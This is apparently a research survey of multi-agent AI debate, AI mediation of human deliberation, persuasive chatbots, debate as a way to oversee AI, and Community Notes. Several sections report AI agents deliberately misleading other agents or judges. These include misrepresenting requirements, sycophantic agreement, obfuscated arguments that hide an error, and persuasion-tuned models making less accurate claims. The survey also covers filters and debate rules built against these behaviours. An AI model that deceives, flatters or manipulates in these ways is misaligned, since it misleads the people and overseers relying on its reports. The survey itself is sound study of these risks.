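The honest outsider helped every group. In the first two rows, the outsider was gpt-oss-120b, a newer reasoning model, so some of the help probably came from its being stronger rather than different. Alice might have done as well by asking gpt-oss-120b alone.

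When a misleading outsider replaced the honest one, scores fell by 49 percentage points for the Llama-3.1-70B agents, 10.5 for the small Llama agents and 7 for the GPT-4.1 agents. The GPT-4.1 agents did about as well as they would have with a third copy of their own model in place of the outsider, so nearly all of their drop came from losing the honest outsider's help. Both Llama groups did much worse than they would have with a third copy.

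The Llama-3.1-70B agents were about as likely to follow bad advice as good advice. In the first revision, they changed 42% of their answers when the outsider was honest and 44% when it was misleading, compared with 12% among copies. Of these changes, 35% ended in a wrong answer with the honest outsider and 90% with the misleading one.

Nilayam and colleagues use these shares of bad changes to work out when to admit an outsider whose honesty is unknown:

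break-even probability that it misleads = gain from an honest outsider / (gain from an honest outsider + loss from a misleading one)

Final accuracy is a better basis for this decision than the share of bad changes, which gives 98% for the Llama-3.1-70B group and so suggests that almost any outsider is worth the risk. That share was already 89% among copies, so it had little room to rise, and it counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as harmful. With the accuracy figures in the table, the same formula gives 59% for Llama-3.1-70B, 96% for GPT-4.1 and 34% for the small Llama model, so weak agents need to be much more careful about whom they let in. The true thresholds are lower if the outsider also gets a vote.

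Nilayam and colleagues then tested whether a group could recover when one of its copies misled the rest. They replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest outsider and looked at problems that every honest agent had solved at first. The table shows how often at least one of those agents ended with the wrong answer.

| Group | No misleading agent | One misleading copy | One misleading copy and an honest outsider |
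|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

All three groups lost fewer correct answers once the outsider joined, although the science group still lost more than it had without a misleading agent. However, the last column includes the outsider's own answers. A strong outsider that rarely changes a correct answer would lower these figures even if the remaining copy were misled as often as before, so the figures don't show that the outsider helped that copy resist being misled.

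The misleading copy did surprisingly little harm to GPT-4.1 on the maths problems. The honest agents finished with the same number of correct answers either way, because the 78 answers that were right only without the copy were offset by 78 that were right only with it. The copy seems to have kept some agents from changing correct answers to wrong ones. More elaborate misleading arguments did not consistently do more harm in this setting, where agents could check the maths themselves.

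Other insiders have done far more damage. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that a single insider cut a debate's accuracy from 69% to 25%, even though only the honest agents' votes counted.

### When agents agree too soon

A debate can also fail when no agent is set up to mislead the others. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task. They ran five-round debates between two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning.

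Their main measure, the collapse rate, covers disagreements in which at least one agent has the right answer. It is the share of these that do not end with every agent right.

| Group size | Collapse rate on MMLU-Pro | Collapse rate on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 55% to 63% | 80% to 86% |
| Three agents | 27% to 37% | 43% to 52% |

Two agents who settled such a disagreement by tossing a coin would have a collapse rate of 50%, so the pairs did worse than chance at reaching the right answer together. However, the collapse rate also counts disagreements that were unresolved at the end, including those where one agent kept the right answer, so a collapse does not always mean that an agent gave in.

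Yao and colleagues investigated why agents abandoned correct answers by having GPT-5-mini rate how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself. On CommonsenseQA, agents with higher ratings abandoned correct answers more often (correlation 0.90). Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the rating depends on whether the agent switched to match the others.

They also varied how agreeable the agents were, using instructions on an eight-point scale from "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to "peacemaker", which puts agreement first. Groups usually did worst when all their members were very agreeable. The best groups generally combined agreeable and resistant members, but a pair of one Qwen and one Llama agent did best on CommonsenseQA when both were resistant.

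Some agreeableness should help. Completely stubborn agents would never abandon a correct answer, but a lone agent with the right answer could never persuade the others, so the debate would end with the same vote it started with.

The evidence for any particular ratio of peacemakers to troublemakers is weak. Choosing the best combination over the worst raised scores by at most 5.9 percentage points, and most of that gain came from avoiding bad combinations. On CommonsenseQA, the best pair of Qwen agents scored 83.9%, against 83.6% for a pair with no instructions about agreeableness. The best pair of one Qwen and one Llama agent scored 82.1%, against 81.0% without the instructions. Yao and colleagues tried 45 combinations for the Qwen pair and 81 for the mixed pair, and the best of so many will look good partly by chance. A designer can still safely conclude that a group of peacemakers is a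 bad idea.

### Whether discussion improves on a vote

Debate takes more computation than voting, because every agent has to read and answer the others. The extra computation can be worthwhile when agents hold different facts, as in a hidden profile, since a vote can't pool those facts. The case for debate is less clear when all the agents have the same material.

Some apparent gains from debate may come from the final vote. In Yao and colleagues' tests, three Qwen agents scored 72.1% on MMLU-Pro after a debate, compared with 66.5% for one agent answering once. Three agents answering separately and then voting might have done as well. In the adversarial study, discussion itself slightly lowered the average accuracy of copies of the same model in all three settings.

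Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compared debate with voting directly. Two agents had to decide whether each of 420 responses written by GPT-4 contained an error. The researchers tried three kinds of debate:

- **Competitive**: each agent defends an assigned answer and tries to convince a judge.
- **Consensus-seeking**: the agents revise their answers towards agreement.
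- **Collaborative**: the agents supply evidence the other has missed and accept its valid points, and then a judge decides. They skip the discussion if their first answers agree.

The table shows results averaged over six pairings of models. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises a missed error more heavily than a false alarm.

| Method | Average score | Lowest and highest | Pairings in which it beat a vote |
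|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 76.7 | 69.1 to 81.5 | |
| Competitive debate | 52.7 | 24.9 to 80.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 80.8 | 75.0 to 85.5 | 5 of 6 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.4 | 79.2 to 86.3 | 6 of 6 |

Competitive debate did badly because its agents were trying to win. If an agent defends its assigned answer equally hard whether or not it is right, its argument has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and tells the judge almost nothing. Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen when both agents play their best strategies, so the contest alone does not guarantee that the judge learns anything. In practice, agents misled the judge by misrepresenting the requirements and making overconfident claims, which was worse than providing no information. A later section discusses debates before human judges, which serve a different purpose.

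When one agent is right and the other wrong, their disagreement signals that someone should look again. Consensus-seeking debate removes that signal by pressing the agents to agree. These debates settled disagreements largely without regard to which agent was right.

Chen and colleagues also prove that collaborative debate does better in theory, but the proof assumes that agents aim to give truthful and useful information. A designer can only ask agents to do this, and a misleading agent would ignore the request.

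The scores overstate how well any of these methods worked. About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a system that flagged every response would score about 89, higher than any average in the table. Debate may therefore have beaten voting partly because it made agents more likely to report errors, and not only because it made them better at telling good responses from bad.

A further test, which measured accuracy in mathematics, gave more modest results. With the same number of model calls, collaborative debate between two small models scored 90.6% on primary-school arithmetic, while repeated answers from the better model alone scored 90.8%. On a much harder exam of 30 problems, debate solved six and the single model solved four. Chen and colleagues showed that discussion can help different models resolve their disagreements, but how much discussion adds to a vote remains uncertain.

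In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents, mostly newer models such as GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions. Agents told to be friendly strongly agreed with 71% to 96% of the messages they answered, while those told to stress-test each other's positions strongly agreed with only 10% to 19%. Yet in more than 90% of comparisons an agent's last choice was the same as its first, so a vote after the debate would usually have had the same result as a vote before it.

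In one debate, two agents both completely disagreed with the claim that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. One challenged two of the other's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. The other conceded both points but still completely disagreed with the claim. The exchange improved the reasoning, which could matter to someone reading it, but the improvement would not show up in a vote.

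The questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the agents should have changed their minds. The agents also tended to agree with each other even without instructions about tone, so they had little to argue about. The experiment does show that the tone of a debate is a poor guide to whether any agent is reconsidering its answer. To find that out, an operator should record each agent's answer before and after every exchange.

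Qian also cites several evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat repeated independent answers on questions with correct answers. A sensible default is therefore to collect independent answers first, vote if they agree, and save discussion for disagreements.

### Defences and the correct dissenter

A defence that stops a misleading agent could also silence an honest agent that is right when the others are wrong. With three honest agents that are each right 70% of the time, the group splits two against one in 63% of cases, and the lone agent is right in 30% of those splits. A rule that ignored the lone agent would then discard the only correct answer.

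Using varied models makes it more likely that at least one will catch an error the others make. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the right agent always prevailed, two different models would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better of the two alone, with larger reductions when the models came from different companies. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini did worse in every kind of debate than one copy alone. But even with varied models, the agent that is right doesn't always prevail. In consensus-seeking debates, stronger agents sometimes abandoned correct judgements to agree with weaker partners.

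Unlike a vote, a judge can overrule the majority. When Yao and colleagues added a judge to their pairs of agents on CommonsenseQA, the collapse rate fell from between 80% and 86% to between 36% and 41%. Some of that fall was automatic, because the judge had to pick an answer, so no disagreement could stay unresolved. In groups of three, the judge still chose a wrong answer in 31% to 59% of disagreements where at least one agent had the right one. Making the judge more or less agreeable had little effect on accuracy.

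A judge that always sides with the majority will overrule a correct dissenter, just as a vote would. A designer could check for this by looking at how the judge rules when the minority is right. The effect of the judge also depends on the format of the debate. When Chen and colleagues swapped one judge for another, the average score changed by 0.03 points in collaborative debates and by 22.88 points in competitive ones.

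Verified quotations give the judge firmer evidence than the agents' confidence. In Chen and colleagues' collaborative debates, agents quote the task's requirements, and a program marks each quotation as verified if it matches the source word for word. This can help an agent that stands alone in thinking a response is faulty, because it can quote the requirement the response breaks, and the judge can see that the requirement is real.

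But an exact quotation can still be irrelevant or selective, just as the tobacco industry's pamphlets could mislead with genuine studies. The check can also count against a dissenter whose point depends on a calculation, or on something missing from the response, because there may be no passage to quote. The judge is told that unverified quotations may not be trustworthy, so an accurate paraphrase in quotation marks could count for less too. The collaborative format stayed well ahead of the other two when the researchers removed quotations along with the agents' stated confidence and self-criticism, so quotations were not the main reason for its success.

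Credit scores go further by determining which agents' messages the others use. Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, trained a small language model to score correct, constructive replies above wrong or misleading ones. Each protected agent uses this model to score every message in a round, then ignores the lowest-scoring agents for the rest of the debate, though other agents may still use their messages.

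Feng and Pan tested the system on groups of five honest and three misleading agents, across six sets of questions. Without misleading agents, the groups were right 97% to 98% of the time. With misleading agents and the filter, they reached 90% to 94% accuracy by the third round against the weaker attacks, and 83% to 88% against the stronger ones. The filter added about 5% to the running time.

The abstract gives a detection rate close to 100% within two rounds, but the detailed results put detection accuracy at 86% to 92%. The filter missed 9% to 14% of the misleading agents and wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of the honest ones. If the false alarms are independent, a group with five honest agents has a 34% to 50% chance of losing at least one of them.

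The exclusion rule adds to the danger because it removes a fixed number of the lowest scorers in every round, even if nobody is misleading anyone. A group of eight honest agents that excluded one member per round could permanently lose three of them in three rounds for no reason. Each agent keeps its own list of members to ignore, but this helps little if they all use the same scoring model, because their lists will probably be the same.

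The risk that the filter silences a correct dissenter depends on how well the scoring model can recognise a right answer. The model was trained to reward correctness rather than agreement, which should protect a dissenter on questions it can score accurately. But it is much smaller than the agents it scores, and on a hard question it may score an unfamiliar correct argument below a familiar wrong one. The false-alarm rates don't show how often this happens, because they combine honest agents that agreed with the majority and honest agents that opposed it. Feng and Pan could calculate a separate rate for each group and run the filter on debates with no misleading agents. They could also let an excluded agent back in when it offers a calculation or a source that the others can check.

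## AI systems as mediators, discussion partners and debaters for people

When people deliberate with the help of AI, the person who disagrees with the group may be right, and a system that summarises the discussion can leave out her point without anyone noticing. AI systems can also influence people more directly by drafting statements for a group to agree on, discussing an issue with one person, or arguing opposite sides before a human judge. In each role, a system may bring out evidence that people had missed, or change their minds for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

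### A mediator that drafts common ground

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it takes a small group, usually of five people, through a question in about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
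2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects statements to show the group.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to draft new statements, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

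The voting rule matters because it can favour a compromise that few people ranked first.

| Neighbours | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Hall | Hall this year, gym next year | Gym |
| Two | Gym | Hall this year, gym next year | Hall |
| One | Hall this year, gym next year | Hall | Gym |

If only first choices counted, the compromise would come last. But three of the five prefer it to the hall and three prefer it to the gym, so a rule that compares the statements in pairs selects it. The machine's rule also prevents several nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.

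### What the Habermas Machine achieved

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine on 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare it with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six, trained one person in each group as the mediator, and paid that person a bonus for every winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced one. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

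The critiques helped, as participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They also ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions that ignored them, so they weren't simply rewarding their own extra effort.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Across three sets of groups totalling 1,692 participants, the score rose by about 8 points on average. In the first set, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so private mediation may matter more than having a machine do it.

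Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, although the machine did not ignore minorities. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and an analysis of the wording gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements and 0.36 in its revised ones.

### Why agreement is not evidence of truth

The machine selects statements that it predicts people will endorse, and it doesn't check facts. Suppose all five neighbours have read a leaflet that says the hall has a ramp. They would endorse a statement mentioning the ramp whether or not the leaflet was right, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the leaflet.

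Mediation can also lose facts that only one person knows, because the participants don't read one another's opinions. If Dana writes that the gym stays open late, the others will learn this only if the machine includes it in a statement.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. They ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population, but left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. The share of participants who thought the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused shifts of this kind. But participants received no new evidence about prisons beyond what the machine passed on from the group's own opinions, so the shift doesn't show that their views became more accurate.

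Agreement is still useful for other purposes. People may endorse a statement because it fairly describes where they differ, which gives them a starting point for a vote or negotiation.

In a later assessment, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) say that the original design prioritised combining opinions fairly over judging their substance. They suggest adding an AI expert that draws on vetted, balanced sources, or letting participants attach notes challenging one another's factual claims. To involve 1,000 residents, they propose forming 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two more stages. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage. A single summary of 1,000 opinions would be much harder to check, and might be bland or include opinions that nobody had expressed.

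They also warn that the machine treats people's stated opinions as sincere. Carl, the ice cream seller, could exploit this by writing that the neighbours need more information before deciding. Almost everyone can endorse a call for more information, so a system that selects for endorsement may turn his delaying tactic into the group's position. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call for tests in which people deliberately try to manipulate the system, and leave open whether participants would act in good faith when real political interests were at stake.

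### Comparing chatbots with Deliberative Polls

A chatbot that discusses politics with one person at a time has no group to reconcile, so researchers need another way to judge its influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses Deliberative Polls as its standard. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups, questions competing experts, and then states its views again. People may accept this as a fair way to change opinion even if they disagree about which way opinion should move.

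Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals concerned taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and how chatbots should behave. In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 US participants rated a set of proposals from 0 to 10 before and after talking to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, while the rest chatted about travel. The discussions lasted about ten minutes on average, and the models had no instructions to persuade.

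About 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said their views had changed. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move as it had in the polls, both on political issues (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel conversations showed no such pattern, so talking to a chatbot was not enough to produce it. The six models had very similar effects, although participants differed in how accurate and enjoyable they found them.

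However, the chatbots did not bring people closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was essentially unchanged after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinions shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a chatbot may challenge its user less than a person with opposing views would, but they did not test this.

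An invented example shows how average opinion can move in the same way while individuals move differently.

| Support for a proposal, 0 to 10 | Alice | Bob | Dana | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| After a Deliberative Poll | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| After separate chatbot conversations | 1 | 7 | 10 | 6 |

The average rises by one point in both cases, so the benchmark's main comparison would count the two results as a match. But the poll brought the three people's views closer together, while the chatbots pushed them further apart. The poll participants also heard the same briefing and one another's reasons. The chatbot users had separate conversations, so they may have no shared evidence for discussing their remaining differences.

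The benchmark can therefore establish whether a model tends to move average opinion in the same direction as a widely respected procedure did. It is most useful for detecting possible problems. If a model moved people the opposite way on many proposals, particularly ones that affect its developer's profits, someone should find out why. A match doesn't show that the new opinions are correct, or that the model changed them by giving good reasons. A mismatch isn't necessarily a fault either, because the model might have better information than the poll's organisers.

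Hewitt and colleagues point out other limits. Poll organisers have to choose what goes into the briefing, and all the data come from the United States. Old polls also go out of date as the facts change, which is why the researchers left out immigration.

### Chatbots that try to persuade

An operator can also instruct a chatbot to argue for one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared such chatbots with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again.

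The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well. One group was the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second experiment, before which they could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

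| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to a conversation on a non-political topic. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI system wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI system to replies of similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its lead therefore seems to come from how much it can say in the time available. The limit changed length and speed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which matters more.

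The advantage extended to behaviour. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children.

An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), examined whether persuasive chatbots give people accurate information. It checked the claims that 19 models made in conversations with nearly 77,000 people. Models that made more checkable claims in a conversation tended to persuade more. But where special training or prompting made the models more persuasive, it also tended to make their claims less accurate. A developer who optimises a model for persuasion may therefore make it less accurate without intending to.

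Checking every claim would help only partly, because a system told to defend a policy can choose true claims that suit its side, as the tobacco industry did with studies. Six replies of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, far more than most people could check in a conversation of about 14 minutes.

These findings are compatible with the comparison with Deliberative Polls. The chatbots in that experiment discussed an issue without an assigned side, and they moved opinions less than the models in the 2025 study did. People who talk to a political chatbot therefore need to know whether someone has given it a side to defend.

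### Two AI systems before a human judge

A person who hears only one advocate can't tell what that advocate has left out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They wanted people to be able to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

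A debate can reduce a large question to one that a person can check. Suppose the neighbours have 100 receipts from last year's party, and Alice has to judge whether the party cost less than £2,000. One AI system says it did, and another says it didn't, pointing to a receipt for £310 that the first system entered as £31. Alice can look at that receipt to see who is right, instead of adding up all 100.

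In the previous section, competitive debates did badly when an AI judged them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead had human judges assess factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, either by hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides or by consulting a single AI adviser. Some judges held mainstream beliefs about these subjects and others were sceptical.

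Judges who heard a debate were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate, depending on the subject, and their confidence was better calibrated. Judges with mainstream beliefs benefited most, gaining up to 15.2 points on the COVID-19 claims. Sceptical judges who had started out wrong also moved towards the accurate answer, gaining 4.7 points. Debate can therefore help people who start with mistaken beliefs, but it may help them less than people who were already closer to the truth. In that case, two divided groups could both become more accurate without coming closer together.

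The result supports using a second advocate rather than relying on a single adviser, but it doesn't show that debate would beat a neutral assistant that sets out the evidence on both sides. The researchers also needed claims with known answers to score the judges, and many political disputes concern values or forecasts, which have no known answers.

### Arguments too long to check

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can win by making an argument whose error would take the honest side too much work to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

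Suppose a dishonest system gives Alice an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. Even the system may be unable to identify the error. Its honest opponent can tell that the conclusion is false but can't locate the error either. If checking a step takes an hour, finding the error will take about 50 hours on average. If the opponent challenges one step at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the error. Otherwise, Alice sees that the challenged step is correct and may conclude that the whole argument is sound.

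Alice could refuse to believe any argument she can't check from start to finish, but she would then reject some true conclusions that need long arguments. This rule would also let someone like Carl block any complicated finding by pointing out that nobody in the room had verified all of it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a different set of rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how probable each one is. The prover can then dispute an estimate as too high or too low. The debate moves to that smaller claim, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

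The estimator no longer has to find the error, because it can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 0.99. That estimate is reasonable if one step is wrong and nobody knows which. If the steps are independent, the probability that they all hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. To defend the argument, the prover would have to show that particular estimates were too low, which is difficult if it can't locate the error either.

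The rules also restrain an unreasonable doubter. If Carl were the estimator and gave every step a low probability, the prover could pick an easily verified step and show that his estimate was wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater can win under these rules with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The 100-step argument is not stable, because changing the estimate for each step from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the probability of the conclusion from 0.37 to 0.90, and few people or systems can tell 0.99 from 0.999. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on so many steps all holding, such as one with several independent lines of support. The proof leaves open how many true claims have such arguments and whether people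 can judge the final steps reliably.

### Tracing and contesting a summary

People in deliberations usually encounter AI through its summaries, which can misrepresent someone even if nobody intended it. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites evidence that AI summaries under-represent minority views and change with the order in which the system reads the contributions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a system that would let participants find and correct such errors.

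The system links every clause of a summary to the contributions that seem to have produced it. It looks for contributions with a similar meaning, then removes a suspected source and rewrites the clause. If the clause changes, the source probably mattered. Alice could ask what her contribution influenced, or where a clause came from. The link would show that someone made a claim, but she would still need evidence that the claim was true.

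The system also scores candidate summaries on more than popularity:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × minority coverage − δ × omitted critiques

Here coverage measures how well the summary reflects each cluster of similar views, and the last term penalises leaving out important criticisms. The weights α, β, γ and δ determine what counts as a good summary. If all the weight is on endorsement, a popular summary can win even if it leaves out a minority entirely. Zaghouani wants organisers and participants' representatives to agree on limits for the weights before the discussion begins. Each summary would also have to name the unresolved conflicts of values.

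Participants could contest a clause that misrepresents them. In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport and 12 of them argue for better disability access. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which were their main point. One of them challenges the clause and chooses one of three alternatives the system offers.

The protection for minorities is weaker than it may appear. Everyone can make at least three challenges per round, and people in under-represented clusters can make more, according to the formula 3 + 2 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the cluster's share of the discussion. In a discussion among 200 people, each member of a group of 12 gets 4.88 challenges. Each member of a group of 100 would get 4 if the same formula applied, so being in the smaller group adds less than one challenge per person. Forcing participants to reconsider a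 whole summary might take 20% of active participants, or 40 people if all 200 are active, and the 12 could not do this alone.

Stronger rights would also give obstructive participants more opportunities. Carl could use all his challenges to delay a summary, and people with fake accounts could pose as a neglected minority. Zaghouani includes checks for sudden floods of similar messages and lets participants appeal if the system flags them by mistake. Detailed links could also discourage people from speaking frankly about sensitive subjects, because others might work out who said what.

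Zaghouani has not yet tested the system. He proposes comparing it with human facilitators and with an AI mediator that lacks these safeguards, and testing it without the links and without the right to challenge. These tests would show whether each feature is worth the extra cost and complexity.

### Leaving the substance to people

Enríquez and colleagues question whether AI should write a group's conclusions at all. They distinguish systems that find agreement among things people have already said from systems that generate a new statement for people to endorse. Pol.is, an online platform, is the first kind. Its participants vote on one another's statements, and it groups people who vote alike. The Habermas Machine is the second kind, which Enríquez and colleagues consider riskier because people could end up with a consensus without doing the reasoning that makes it valuable.

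Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Participants in the Habermas Machine never talk to one another, which protects shy people from social pressure but gives nobody a chance to build trust.

Some developers of deliberation tools go further and propose that people do all the reasoning about the substance. AI would map the discussion, show where a question needs attention, introduce people who might make progress together and flag patterns of poor reasoning. The Consilience controller improved decisions among AI agents in much this way.

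Under this proposal, a chatbot could not flood a discussion with its own arguments, but organising the discussion would still affect its outcome. If the system sent everyone to discuss the hall's rent and nobody to discuss the gym's ramp, it would influence the decision without stating an opinion. Deciding what counts as poor reasoning also takes judgement about the subject. Participants would need to see why the system had directed their attention to one point and be able to direct it elsewhere. Another drawback of the rule is that an AI system that knew the hall had closed for repairs could not tell the participants.

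Help with wording falls between organising a discussion and arguing in it. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online political conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The user could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents express their views. Neither person's policy positions changed, which suggests that AI can improve how people argue without influencing what they conclude.

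*Habermolt* (2026) proposes almost the opposite, with AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because existing AI mediators still require participants to read, write and return as the discussion develops. Human attention therefore limits how many people can take part. Representatives would remove much of that burden, but people would also miss arguments that might have changed their minds. If Alice sent a representative to choose the party venue, it could tell the others about the gym's kitchen only if she had told it about the kitchen beforehand.

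## Checking tools and standards of conduct for AI participants

People can agree on a well-drafted statement even if no one has checked its claims. Checking tools put corrections and sources next to the claims people read. Standards of conduct call for the AI systems in a discussion to be honest and open to correction from the start.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes lets volunteers on X write short corrections, usually with sources, to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. The system began as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar approaches.

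A majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. X's algorithm instead treats each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The Community Notes algorithm has no direct data on raters' politics, so it infers their viewpoints from past ratings. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that these inferred viewpoints closely match political left and right. The algorithm attributes support that comes mainly from one side to a note's slant and counts the remaining support as helpfulness. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a note must have a helpfulness score above 0.4 and a slant of less than 0.5 in either direction to be displayed.

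Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people, all equally generous, rate two notes. The baseline is 0.4, and viewpoints are −1 for the left and +1 for the right.

| | Helpful, say the left | Helpful, say the right | Helpful, say all 100 | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 45% | 85% | 0.30 |
| Note B | 85% | 80% | 84% | 0.43 |

A simple vote would score the notes almost equally, but the algorithm shows only Note B. The real algorithm also pulls a note's score towards zero until the note has enough ratings, so a good note that few people have rated stays hidden.

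Agreement between opponents guards against partisan notes, but it doesn't prove that a note is true. If both camps believe the same myth, both may rate a note that repeats it as helpful. Under this rule, an accurate note also stays hidden if one camp consistently rejects it, however much evidence the note cites.

### Accuracy, coverage and speed

The notes that X does show seem to be mostly accurate and to reduce reposting. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% once a post carried a note. Miller and colleagues run the system for X, but other researchers carried out both studies.

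But most notes never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes written up to July 2024 and found that X had shown only 10% of them. Of those, 30.2% later disappeared as more ratings came in. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that 87.9% of health notes never collected enough votes for a verdict. Small languages fare worst. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, found 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each, and 42 of those had no note rated helpful.

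Notes also arrive late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) puts the median time from a post to its first helpful note at 15.3 hours, and by then many people may have read the post and moved on.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes. Both people and AI may write notes, but only people rate them, a division of labour set out in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a version X added in February 2026, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors refine it through ratings and suggestions.

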